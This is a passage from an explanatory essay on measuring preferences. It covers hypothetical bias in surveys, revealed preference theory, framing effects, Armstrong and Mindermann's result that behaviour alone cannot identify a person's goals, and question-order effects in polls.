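In *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004) tested the theory at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. Groups of visitors voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke a world record. In some groups, a majority "yes" was binding. In others, the experimenters rolled a ten-sided die after the vote to decide whether it was binding, and in one treatment the vote was purely hypothetical.

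| Chance that a majority "yes" binds | Voted "yes" | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45.8% | 96 |
| 80% | 41.3% | 46 |
| 50% | 48.1% | 52 |
| 20% | 44.0% | 50 |
| 0% | 60.3% | 58 |

As the theory predicts, the size of the chance made no visible difference as long as it was above zero. Support was about 15 points higher in the hypothetical vote than in the other votes pooled. But the samples were small, so the results are compatible with a true excess of 1 to 29 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference between a certain vote and an uncertain one.

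Other groups had a reason to vote "yes" even if they would not pay $10 for the stub. If the proposal passed, the die decided whether they paid or got the stub free. With a 20 percent chance of paying, a "yes" that decides the vote costs $2 on average, so anyone who values the stub at more than $2 should support the proposal, and 71.4 percent did. With an 80 percent chance of paying, the threshold is $8, and support was 58.2 percent. People seem to have responded to the incentives as well as to the question.

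In *Consequentiality* (2013), Carson, Groves and List later relaxed the assumption that voters maximise expected utility, which does not hold for people who make Allais's choices. A more serious worry is that the theory shows only that respondents have an incentive to answer honestly, not how large it is. Suppose a respondent has a one in a million chance of tipping a decision that would gain her $20. Her honest answer is then worth two thousandths of a cent to her, and even a slight wish to seem generous could outweigh it. Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau ran a field experiment on repeated yes/no choices, and concluded in *Truth in Consequentiality* that surveys can elicit the truth if people see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. The theory does not explain this condition, because it implies that any chance of influence is enough.

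These experiments compare groups, so they also provide little evidence of how well one person's hypothetical "yes" predicts that person's real vote. If everyone who would vote for the ticket stub in a real vote would also do so hypothetically, then 45.8/60.3, or 76 percent, of those who vote "yes" hypothetically would do the same in a real vote. But if many people changed sides in both directions, the same totals could arise with a figure as low as 10 percent. Most of the wider literature has the same limitation. In 86 percent of the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected, different people answered the hypothetical and the real question. Group comparisons are enough for a marketing department, but they are much less useful to the recruiter, who wants to know about one engineer.

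### Correcting the answers

Crane reports that Penn and Hu found that stressing to people that their answers matter cut the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95 percent. *Cheap talk*, in which the researcher warns respondents that people often overstate what they will spend and asks them not to, cut it by 41 percent. Asking people afterwards how sure they were, and adjusting for their certainty, cut it by 99 percent.

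Carson and Groves object that researchers tend to count anything that lowers the estimates as a success. A respondent told that others say "yes" and then fail to pay may infer that the product disappoints its buyers, or that the scheme will collapse for lack of money. Either belief would give him a good reason to say "no" without making him more honest. Carson and Groves object less to a softer script that only reminds people to consider whether they can afford to pay. Results with cheap talk have been erratic. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, offer one explanation, that it works better where the bias is larger. Some apparent failures may come from studies with little bias to remove.

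The certainty question gives researchers more control. Suppose 60 of 100 people say "yes". The researcher asks those 60 to rate how sure they are from 1 to 10, and counts anyone below a chosen cutoff as a "no". If 45 of them give a rating of 7 or more and 30 give a rating of 9 or more, a cutoff of 7 leaves 45 yeses and a cutoff of 9 leaves 30. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, conclude from another meta-analysis that this method works better than cheap talk and can eliminate the bias or even overcorrect it.

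That flexibility is also a weakness, because the researcher can only find the right cutoff by observing real payments. If 45 people would really pay, a cutoff of 7 is right and a cutoff of 9 is too strict. Researchers have no real payments to observe for an oil spill, and a cutoff that worked for chocolates may not work for seabirds. Even a cutoff that gives the correct total may turn the wrong people's answers into "no". Still, the success of certainty questions indicates that many of the people who say "yes" but would not pay know that they are unsure, and a format with only two answers gives them no way to say so.

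### Surveys and referendums

Hypothetical answers predict real choices best when the real choice is also a vote. Carson and Groves point out that polls taken close to an election are on average excellent predictors of the result, and that the few contingent valuation surveys with a directly comparable referendum have closely matched the referendum's result.

Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on individual immigrants' citizenship applications, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared the results with surveys in which Swiss respondents judged invented applicants who differed in the same characteristics, such as country of origin. They reported in 2015 that the surveys recovered the effects of these characteristics remarkably well. In the best design, which showed respondents two applicants side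 by side, the estimated effects were on average within about 2 percentage points of those in the real votes.

This is strong evidence that people who answer hypothetical questions about strangers weigh the same things as people who decide the strangers' future, but it concerns only differences between applicants. If the survey had raised support for every applicant by ten points, those differences would have matched just as well. A single voter almost never decides a referendum, so a vote, like a survey answer, has little consequence for the person who gives it. Surveys may predict votes well partly because of this similarity, so the match is weaker evidence about choices such as moving to Copenhagen, where one person bears all the consequences.

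The difference between levels and effects also matters in experiments, because many researchers ask hypothetical questions only to learn whether a treatment changes the answers. In a working paper first released in 2024, Jack Fitzgerald argued that the usual measures of hypothetical bias do not show whether such comparisons are reliable. If a leaflet about wetlands raises hypothetical support from 60 to 70 percent and real support from 45 to 55, the hypothetical answers are 15 points too high with and without the leaflet, but they give its effect exactly. If hypothetical support instead rises from 40 to 60 percent while real support stays at 50, the bias averages zero across the two groups, but the hypothetical answers suggest a 20-point effect that does not exist.

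Price is one such treatment, and the evidence on it is less reassuring than the Swiss result. Whitehead and colleagues retested differences between versions of a survey. In 9 of the 15 cases where they had found a difference in value, sensitivity to price also differed between the versions. They suggest that people may respond less to price when the scenario is hypothetical. If so, a hypothetical survey would underestimate how many supporters would be lost at a higher price, even if it were right about the average.

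### Choice as the standard

All these comparisons treat the real choice as the truth and the hypothetical answer as a prediction of it. The American economist Paul Samuelson gave economists a reason to do so in 1938. He wanted a theory of demand that made no claims about what goes on in people's minds, and proposed to base it on what they buy. Its main assumption, later called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another never buys the second when they can afford the first.

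A shopper spends $20 a week on bread and cheese. In the first week a loaf costs $2 and a cheese $4, and he buys two loaves and four cheeses. In the second week the prices are swapped, and he buys four loaves and two cheeses. Each basket would have cost only $16 in the week when he bought the other. He has therefore chosen each basket over the other, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. An economist can see this from his receipts without asking him anything.

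Amartya Sen attacked the programme in a lecture published in 1973, and thought it perverse to refuse to learn about people by talking to them. He observed that hardly anybody had tested the axiom on real shoppers, and that economists believed it because it sounds reasonable as a statement about preferences in the ordinary sense, which the theory was supposed to do without. He also argued that choices can misrepresent preferences. Suppose the police question two prisoners separately. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will do better if neither confesses than if both do. If they follow a code against informing, both will keep quiet. An observer who sees only their behaviour will conclude that each prefers silence to a shorter sentence, although each might sincerely say that he wants the shorter sentence and is keeping quiet because of the code.

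A defender of the link between preference and choice can reply that a prisoner who keeps the code prefers keeping it, all things considered. This preserves the link but changes what the preference is about. The prisoner now ranks informing and going home early against keeping the code and staying longer, rather than just a shorter sentence against a longer one, and an observer needs to know about the code to describe his options that way.

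Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, raised a related difficulty about belief. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to life with her. Inferring his preference from his choice requires knowing what he believed. Hausman concluded that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs, so economists have to consider mental states.

In 2021 the philosopher Johanna Thoma defended revealed preference theory against this line of criticism. She accepts that an economist must describe the options as the chooser understands them, which means referring to some mental states. Romeo saw his options as death and a life without Juliet. But Thoma argues that once the economist has described the options properly, a preference can be a pattern in what people choose among them, and the reasons for wanting such a theory still hold. The economist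 need not say, for instance, whether Romeo acted from grief or from a sense of honour.

Thoma's defence successfully answers the charge of incoherence. It also means that purchase records are less sufficient on their own than Samuelson hoped, because interpreting them requires knowing how the buyer understood his options, and the easiest way to find that out is usually to ask him. On her account, what people say can be evidence of what they were choosing between, even if their preference does not consist in what they say.

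A second difficulty is that people never face most of the alternatives they have views about. For example, nobody can choose to buy an Alaska without the oil spill. The woman deciding about Christmas has 256 possible strategies even with only three things to find out. An observer who sees her drive off through the snow learns what she does in one set of circumstances, but not what she would have done had her father's cough been worse, so half the strategies remain possible. Even if the observer learned which strategy she had picked as the best, that would settle her preference between only 255 of the 32,640 pairs of strategies.

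If preferences are only patterns in actual choices, she has no preference about most of this, which few people will accept. The natural fix is to count what she *would* choose if somebody gave her the choice. That standard is itself hypothetical, and her answer to "Would you drive if his cough were worse?" is one of the few ways to estimate what she would choose. Contingent valuation began with goods that have no market, so this is the only standard available for its most important uses. Researchers can check what people say about market goods such as strawberries against their real choices, and hope that the result also holds for goods without a market, such as seabirds.

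### A room with two buttons

An imagined choice may not reveal a preference, because we can imagine asking someone to choose even when the question makes no sense. The online post *A short dialogue on comparability of values* makes this point humorously. One speaker claims that all of a person's values are comparable, because we can ask the person to choose between, say, a candlelit dinner and a walk on the beach at sunset. If the person cannot choose, the two are worth about the same. The other speaker wonders whether abstract things are then comparable by weight, since we can also ask people whether one mile is heavier than one hour. The first calls this question nonsense and says that value shows itself in actions as well as answers, since we can imagine a person in a room with two buttons. The second replies that one button could be labelled "one mile is heavier than one hour" and the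 other could say the reverse.

The author argues that because we can ask people anything, their ability to answer a question is no evidence that it means something. This is a good argument against inferring that a preference exists just because we can ask about it. It applies to the 33 percent of people in Cincinnati who took a side on an invented law. By the same argument, replacing verbal answers with button presses does not help if pressing the button is only another way of giving the verbal answer.

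It has less force against real choices, because the dinner button produces a dinner, whereas the mile button produces nothing that depends on whether a mile is heavier. One reader of the dialogue replied similarly that the difference lies in the outcomes people intend when they press. In Carson and Groves's terms, the mile button is an inconsequential question, to which any answer is as good as any other. If an experimenter attached $10 to one of the buttons, most people would press it, but this would reveal a preference for $10.

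Even consistent answers to the question about weights would not measure weight. A man might always press the button for whichever thing comes first in the alphabet, and so answer that an hour is heavier than a mile and a mile heavier than a week. His answers would be complete and transitive, and a utility function would represent them perfectly, but any preference they revealed would be about which button to press.

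The dialogue leaves a harder case between the dinner button and the mile button. An imagined button that restores the Alaskan shoreline for $50 would have consequences if someone pressed it, like the dinner button, but nobody will ever offer it, like the mile button. It seems to belong with the dinner button because a person who pressed it could come to regret it. He might visit the shore, or miss the $50, and decide that he had chosen badly. Nobody could discover in that way that he had been wrong about the mile.

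## Separating error from preference in inconsistent answers

In the dispute about utility functions, the realist held that inconsistent answers are measurement noise and need not mean that the preference itself is inconsistent. The sceptic replied that calling them noise requires a way to tell noise from signal. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and each adds something that isn't in the answers.

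Take the sceptic's loop again. A man planning a holiday says that he prefers A (the seaside) to B (the mountains), B to C (a city), and C to A. If exactly one of his answers is a slip, his ranking depends on which one it was:

| Answer treated as the slip | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Knowing how often he slips does not help the interviewer identify his favorite. Suppose the interviewer initially considers all six possible rankings equally likely, and each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. If his true ranking is in the table, his answers contain one slip and have probability e(1 − e)². If it is one of the other three, they contain two slips and have probability e²(1 − e). By Bayes' theorem, each ranking in the table then has probability (1 − e)/3, and each of the others has probability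 e/3. If he slips one time in ten, these are 30 percent and about 3 percent. The seaside comes first in one ranking of each kind, so the probability that he likes it best is (1 − e)/3 + e/3 = 1/3, whatever e is, which is the same as before he answered.

### Errors as chance

One remedy is to ask the same questions many times. A *random utility model* treats each answer as the result of fixed utilities and chance. In the version that OPEN used for news articles, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(u(A) − u(B)). The researcher then finds the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. If the man's utilities are 1 for the seaside, 0.5 for the mountains and 0 for the city, he will choose the seaside over the mountains 62 percent of the time, the mountains over the city 62 percent of the time, and the city over the seaside 27 percent of the time. He will produce the loop above in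 about one interview in ten, and the opposite loop equally often. His ranking never changes, so enough interviews will reveal it, even though about a fifth of them will contain a loop.

We can test this model. It predicts that the two loops are equally common, because the utilities cancel when we multiply the odds around a loop, leaving 1. If he gave one loop ten times as often as the other, his answers could not come from a fixed ranking with errors of this kind.

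Even if he passes the test, the ranking may not reflect what he wants, because the model treats only random variation as error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people also make systematic errors, which distort the inference.

An online essay, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, summarises a 1993 theory by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend in which chance variation in attention can make a person's answers inconsistent. For example, a cautious bet gains 200 units of utility if it rains and loses 200 if it doesn't, while a bold bet loses 500 if it rains and gains 500 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a weight of w values the cautious bet at 400w − 200 and the bold one at 500 − 1000w, so she takes the cautious bet whenever w is above one half.

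Suppose the actual chance of rain is 45 percent. The bold bet is then worth 50 on average and the cautious bet −20. But if rain is easy to picture, and the weight she gives it varies uniformly between 0.4 and 0.7, she will take the cautious bet two-thirds of the time. A random utility model will rank the cautious bet higher, while an analyst who attributes her cautious choices to attention will rank the bold bet higher. Both accounts predict the same frequencies, so observing more choices between these two bets cannot show which is right. In fuller versions of the theory, people who deliberate longer are more likely to choose the better option, which may be a reason to trust slow answers, but the theorist has already defined "better" by assigning the payoffs.

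### Recording the frame

If errors tend to go in one direction, something in the situation may be causing this. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, therefore record the frame along with each choice. A frame might be the order of a list, a default or a deadline. They write c(A, f) for what a person chooses from a set of options A under a frame f.

One model concerns limited attention. Suppose a shopper reads only the first two items on a list that shows a kettle, a toaster and a blender, in that order. She likes the blender best and the kettle least, so she buys the toaster. If the kettle sells out, the blender moves up to second place and she buys it instead. She seems to have reversed her preference between the toaster and the blender if an observer knows only what was on sale and what she bought. An observer who also knows how she reads the list can work out that she prefers the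 blender to the toaster and the toaster to the kettle.

Their model of a person who takes the first option that is good enough is less encouraging. Suppose the man values the seaside at 9, the mountains at 6 and the city at 3, and accepts anything above 5. He will take whichever of the seaside and the mountains comes first in the brochure. An observer who ignores the order will conclude that he is indifferent between them and likes both better than the city. That ranking is complete, transitive and consistent with every choice he makes, but it is wrong because he values the seaside more than the mountains. An observer who records the order can see that he follows the list and need not be indifferent, but still can't tell which of the two he likes better.

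The method also requires researchers to decide what counts as a frame, which is supposed to be irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who chooses a different man for each woman. Her choice varies with the woman just as a shopper's choice varies with a list, but the woman is a good reason to choose differently. The choices alone don't show this difference. When "forbid" and "allow" produce different answers, researchers must likewise judge whether the verb gave respondents any relevant information.

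### Keeping what no frame overturns

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from similar records but use them to decide what would make a person better off. Their rule ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is framed. Suppose a student choosing between a keyboard and cash takes the keyboard over any amount up to $20 after seeing a low number, and up to $50 after seeing a high one. The rule ranks the keyboard above $15 and below $60. It does not rank the keyboard against $35, because his choice between them depends on which number he saw.

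Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves some pairs unranked because it never declares an option the person chose to be worse than an available alternative. They prove that any other rule that meets this condition ranks fewer pairs.

The rule also avoids loops if the person has chosen from every finite set of options. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. Then the person would never choose B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available. This would leave nothing to choose when all three are available, which contradicts the assumption that the person has chosen from every finite set.

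An interviewer who asks only about pairs loses this protection, because the man's three answers form a loop under this rule too. She has to let him choose among all three holidays at once. If he picks the seaside (A), the rule keeps A over B and B over C but drops C over A, because he has now chosen A with C available. The rule does not put A over C in its place, because he chose the city (C) when only those two were on offer. If he picks the city from the three instead, the rule drops B over C. One extra question therefore identifies the answer to discard, but only if his choice among the three is not itself a mistake.

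Like Salant and Rubinstein, Bernheim and Rangel must distinguish the frame from the options. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else chose for the person. A car is still red when a friend picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The moment at which the person himself decides is not part of the friend's choice, so it belongs to the frame. They allow others to make the distinction differently. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* objects that frames matter for welfare even when people cannot control them at the moment of choice.

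Economists also need to decide which choices to count. Someone may plan on Monday to eat fruit on Tuesday, then eat cake instead. One economist will discard the cake as a lapse of self-control, and another will discard the plan because people only appreciate cake properly when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle this, and by default they count both. Their rule also cannot detect a mistake that a person makes however the question is framed. If ten people had asked the woman in October about the Christmas visit, each with a different wording that left out her father, she might have said "yes" every time, and the rule would have ranked the visit above staying at home.

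### From consistent choosers to everyone else

Most surveys put a question to each person only once, so nobody can see which respondents would change their answers. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much a researcher can still infer. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40 percent give permission. When they have to opt out, 65 percent let the company go ahead. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

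- The default does not change what a customer wants.
- The customers who face each default are alike, as they would be if the company assigned defaults at random.
- A customer who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers that choice.
- The default never pushes anybody away from itself.

Anyone who chooses against the default must then be a consistent chooser. So 40 percent of customers would give permission either way, 35 percent would refuse either way, and the remaining 25 percent follow the default. Among the consistent customers, 0.40/0.75, or 53 percent, prefer to share their data.

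The same calculation works on the earlier example of people who say "yes" to anything, where averaging the two versions of the question gave an estimate more than double the true support for Leeds. Goldin and Reck's formula counts the 7 percent who said "no" to Copenhagen as consistent supporters of Leeds and the 63 percent who said "no" to Leeds as consistent supporters of Copenhagen. Leeds's share of the consistent supporters is therefore 7/(7 + 63), which is exactly the true 10 percent.

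It gives the right figure for the whole population because, in the example, people who say "yes" to anything are as likely to prefer Leeds as everybody else. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent. In the privacy example, if s is the proportion of inconsistent customers who would prefer to share their data, the proportion of all customers who would prefer to share is 0.40 + 0.25s, which lies between 40 and 65 percent. The answers don't determine s. Goldin and Reck expect that consistent and inconsistent people will often have different preferences, for instance because people with more at stake take more trouble to override the default. In data on workplace pensions, they found a strong relationship between how sensitive employees were to the default and whether they preferred to enrol.

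Researchers can make some progress by comparing people of similar age or education. Goldin and Reck also propose changing how carefully people choose, for example by having some memorise a ten-digit number first. Suppose this lowers the permission rate under opt-in from 40 to 30 percent and raises it under opt-out from 65 to 70 percent. Consistent sharers then fall by 10 percentage points and consistent refusers by 5, so two thirds of the people whom the task made inconsistent prefer to share. This is direct evidence about people whom a distraction can make inconsistent. Applying it to those who follow the default even without a distraction requires a further assumption.

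The fourth assumption also matters a great deal. Suppose that 35 percent of customers always defy the default, 60 percent always follow it and 5 percent always give permission. The totals are again 40 and 65 percent, but only one customer in twenty is consistent, and the proportion who prefer to share could be anything from 5 to 100 percent. Goldin and Reck also acknowledge that if consistent people share a bias unrelated to the default, their method will incorrectly count it as a preference.

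### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann show that no amount of data makes these assumptions unnecessary. They describe a person by a *reward function* R and a *planner* p. The reward function scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

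Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy. So even an observer who knew what someone would do in every situation could not rule out any goal. Asking the person does not avoid the problem, because answering is an action, so the policy already includes everything they would say.

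Take the man with the three holidays. A sensible explanation of his loop might be that he ranks the seaside first and the city last, and slipped on the last question. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy equally well, which in his case come to this:

- *A perfect maximiser.* Each answer he actually gives has a reward of 1 and every other answer has 0, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This also earns him the most possible in the long run.
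- *A perfect minimiser of the opposite goal.* Each answer he gives has a reward of −1 and every other answer has 0, and he always takes the action with the lowest reward.
- *An indifferent creature of habit.* Every action has a reward of 0, and he behaves as he does regardless.

The perfect maximiser is the realist's artefact. Its utility function rewarded it for doing whatever the person would have done. All three explanations are absurd, but each predicts the person's answers exactly as well as the sensible explanation does.

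Scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields the policy, so the pair's program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a brief instruction, such as "reward exactly this" or "do this whatever the reward", so its program is only slightly longer than the shortest possible. Occam's razor therefore favours the absurd pairs or at best does not exclude them.

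Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. We can explain the behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it acts, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer. But under the new explanation, the person wants the opposite and fails at everything.

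These results require a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible explanation could have the shortest program of all. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. The further claim that sensible explanations are *more* complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much a sensible explanation must specify, such as why an arbitrary number affects what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation will be only about as simple as the absurd ones, so choosing the simplest explanation will still not single it out.

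The theorem leaves open the possibility of knowing preferences, but implies that observers need assumptions they cannot derive from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A random utility model makes one such assumption, that the planner maximises with random errors. People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions.

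Information about how a person reached a decision can help separate error from preference. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he probably will. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only to a reader who knew what the variables stood for, and the variables in a human brain are not labeled.

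Armstrong later proposed taking some of the assumptions from what people say. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, an online post, he starts from *partial preferences*, simple statements that A is better than B, each stored with the speaker's mental picture of the situation. The "yes" in October would be stored with the picture of a day when somebody else cooks. People also have preferences about how to settle conflicts among their preferences, and the procedure applies these first and works down towards a utility function over histories. The post is sympathetic to the proposal but questions whether it is feasible, because finding out what somebody pictured already requires a good understanding of people, and because people often recommend principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if anyone applied them.

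### The agent beneath the errors

Some of these methods assume that removing the errors will reveal a consistent preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge that assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They describe how economists commonly treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

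Suppose a diner takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the cake is at the back. He knows how both taste and how healthy each is, but he wants cake more when it is close to him. Neither choice comes from faulty reasoning, so correcting his reasoning would change neither. An economist who calls one of the choices a mistake has to assume that part of the diner has preferences that don't depend on where the cake is, and nothing in the diner's behaviour suggests that such a part exists.

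The objection is most damaging when a method assigns preferences to inconsistent people. Goldin and Reck assume that every customer who follows the default prefers one option, but perhaps many of them have no preference until they see the form. Goldin and Reck say that anyone who takes this view can use only the 53 percent figure for consistent choosers. The objection applies much less to Bernheim and Rangel, because they deliberately make no claim about the objectives behind a choice. They don't rank the keyboard against $35, which is consistent with there being no underlying preference between the two.

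Daniel Hausman questioned the criticisms, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Another defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which we can understand as how well a person's attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an economist who purifies preferences asks what a coherent version of somebody's attitudes would be, and need not imagine a second reasoner inside the head. This answers the objection about psychology. But the holiday loop has three equally coherent repairs, so the economist cannot use coherence to choose between them unless the man has other relevant attitudes.

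People regularly recognise some of their own answers as mistakes without consulting a hidden ranking of everything. In December the woman withdrew her "yes" because she had given it without considering her father, whom she already cared about in October. Her reason is specific, and it would be just as good if she had no settled preference about most other things. Infante and colleagues' argument counts against the idea that removing mistakes must leave a complete ranking that framing cannot affect. It gives much less reason to doubt that some answers are mistakes.

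But people's judgments about their own mistakes can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If the order in which people hear arguments affects which answer they call a mistake, that judgment needs checking as much as the answer did. The man with the holidays may look at his three answers together and say that he misread the last question, which gives the interviewer a reason to reverse that answer and leave the others alone. If he instead rereads all three and stands by them, the interviewer can't identify an error from either his answers or his opinion of them.

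## A formal map from questions to reactions

The identification thesis, Bernheim and Rangel's rule, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem all concern what a person would say or do in situations that mostly never arise. A *response function* takes a question, put in a given way at a given time, and returns the answer the person would give, or the probabilities of the possible answers. Its definition has to settle several things that everyday talk about what somebody "would say" leaves open.

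### People, questions and answers

The function describes a person at a particular time. The woman would have said "yes" in October to spending Christmas at her sister's and "no" in December, so her response function changed. Tiredness and hunger also affect answers, so it is safest to define the function for the person's complete physical state, though nobody could write that state down.

A sentence alone does not determine a reaction. The woman might say "yes" to her sister on the telephone and "I'll have to see" to the same words in an email from her brother-in-law. The inputs must therefore be physical events, each with a wording, a speaker, a tone of voice and a medium. The number of possible inputs is very large, since twenty-six letters and a space make about 10¹⁴³ different strings of 100 characters, and varying the tone adds more. Most of these strings are gibberish, but a person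 would react to gibberish too, probably by saying "What?"

Reactions are also physical events, such as sounds, nods and ticks in boxes, so the function needs a rule for classifying each one as "yes", "no" or "neither". We have to decide in advance how to count "I suppose so", a shrug or ten seconds of silence. The rule can't depend on what the person wants, because the function would then presuppose the preferences it is meant to help us find.

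### If her sister had asked

Suppose the sister asks about Christmas only on evenings when she knows that their father is well, which is half of all evenings. On those evenings the woman says "yes" with probability 0.9. On the others she would say "yes" with probability 0.2 if asked. Anyone who listens to the calls will hear "yes" nine times in ten when the sister asks. If the sister flipped a coin each evening to decide whether to ask, the proportion would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Last Tuesday the father was ill and the sister did not ask. The woman's response function for that evening should give "yes" a probability of 0.2, because that is the probability that she would have said it if asked.

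*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) draws a similar distinction using a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if somebody had *forced* them to attend, or if we had *observed* them attending. The answers can differ because a student who turns up by choice is probably keener.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl bases his method on forcing. His causal models contain an equation for each variable, which states how it depends on the others. We *intervene* on a variable by deleting its equation and setting its value directly, leaving the other equations unchanged. For Tuesday, we delete the equation that makes the sister's question depend on the father's health, specify that she asks, keep the fact that he is ill, and calculate the woman's answer.

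The American philosopher David Lewis used possible worlds instead. On his account, "If her sister had asked, she would have said yes" is true if the woman says "yes" in the worlds most like ours in which her sister asks. The result depends on which worlds count as most like ours. If we hold the laws of nature fixed and change earlier events so that the sister has her usual reason to ask, the father will be well on Tuesday, and we get 0.9 again. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *backtracking*. Lewis avoided it by allowing a "small miracle", in which history stays as it was until just before the call, when a few neurons in the sister's brain fire in violation of the laws of nature and she asks.

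The miracle may interfere with the sister's reasons for asking, but it must also leave alone whatever leads the woman from the question to her answer. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of Lewis's account in which each possible state contains both facts and causal rules, and the nearest states preserve as much of both as possible. In its example, pressing a key makes a video game character jump, but nobody is pressing it. One of the nearest states in which somebody presses the key keeps the rule, and the character jumps. Another drops the rule but preserves one more fact, that the character stays where it is. So we can conclude only that the character *might* jump, unless we add that the rule survives. A response function needs the same addition for whatever produces the woman's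 answer.

### Chance

Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of luck, so the function should give probabilities. But the probabilities for separate questions do not determine how the answers would fit together. Suppose the man planning his holiday has a two-thirds chance of choosing the seaside over the mountains, the mountains over a city, and a city over the seaside. Park and colleagues allow events in different possible worlds to share any amount of information, from none at all to complete *synchronisation*, and this makes a large difference to him:

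- He may wake up each day with one of three consistent rankings, each equally likely, in which two of these three preferences hold. He then never has a loop.
- His answers may be independent. He then has this loop with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent, and the opposite loop with probability (1/3)³, or about 4 percent.
- One random event may settle all three answers together. He then has this loop two thirds of the time and the opposite loop the rest of the time, so he is never consistent.

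His probabilities for each single question are the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, an interviewer would need his answers to three questions, all given from exactly the same state.

### Only one question can come first

That is impossible in practice, since a second question reaches someone whom the first has already changed. The definition therefore needs one more rule, which is that every question goes to the person as they were before any other. With this rule, we can write the response function at time t as

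Fₜ(q, a) is the probability that the person's reaction would count as a if somebody asked them question q at time t, without asking any other question first.

A Gallup poll from September 1997 shows why the rule matters. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, describe how interviewers asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half the sample heard about Clinton first. In first place Clinton got 50 percent and Gore 68. In second place Clinton rose to 57 percent and Gore fell to 60, so an 18-point gap shrank to 3. About one respondent in eight answered neither "yes" nor "no" to at least one of the questions. The others answered as follows:

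| Called honest | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both men | 219 | 243 |
| Only Clinton | 20 | 11 |
| Only Gore | 79 | 86 |
| Neither man | 129 | 92 |
| Total | 447 | 432 |

Pollsters can avoid the problem for a population by asking different people different first questions, but this is impossible with one person. Measuring the woman's utilities would take 98 answers about Christmas, and at most one of them would be a value of her response function in its original state, because she would give the other 97 after already answering questions.

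We could drop the rule and define the function for sequences of questions instead. But 98 questions can be asked in about 10¹⁵⁴ orders, and if her answers depend on the order, someone still has to decide which order counts.

### The QQ equality

In the Gallup poll, 99 of the 447 people asked about Clinton first (22.1 percent) gave different answers to the two questions, as did 97 of the 432 people asked about Gore first (22.5 percent). The order of the questions changed how many people called each man honest but hardly changed how many gave different answers about the two men.

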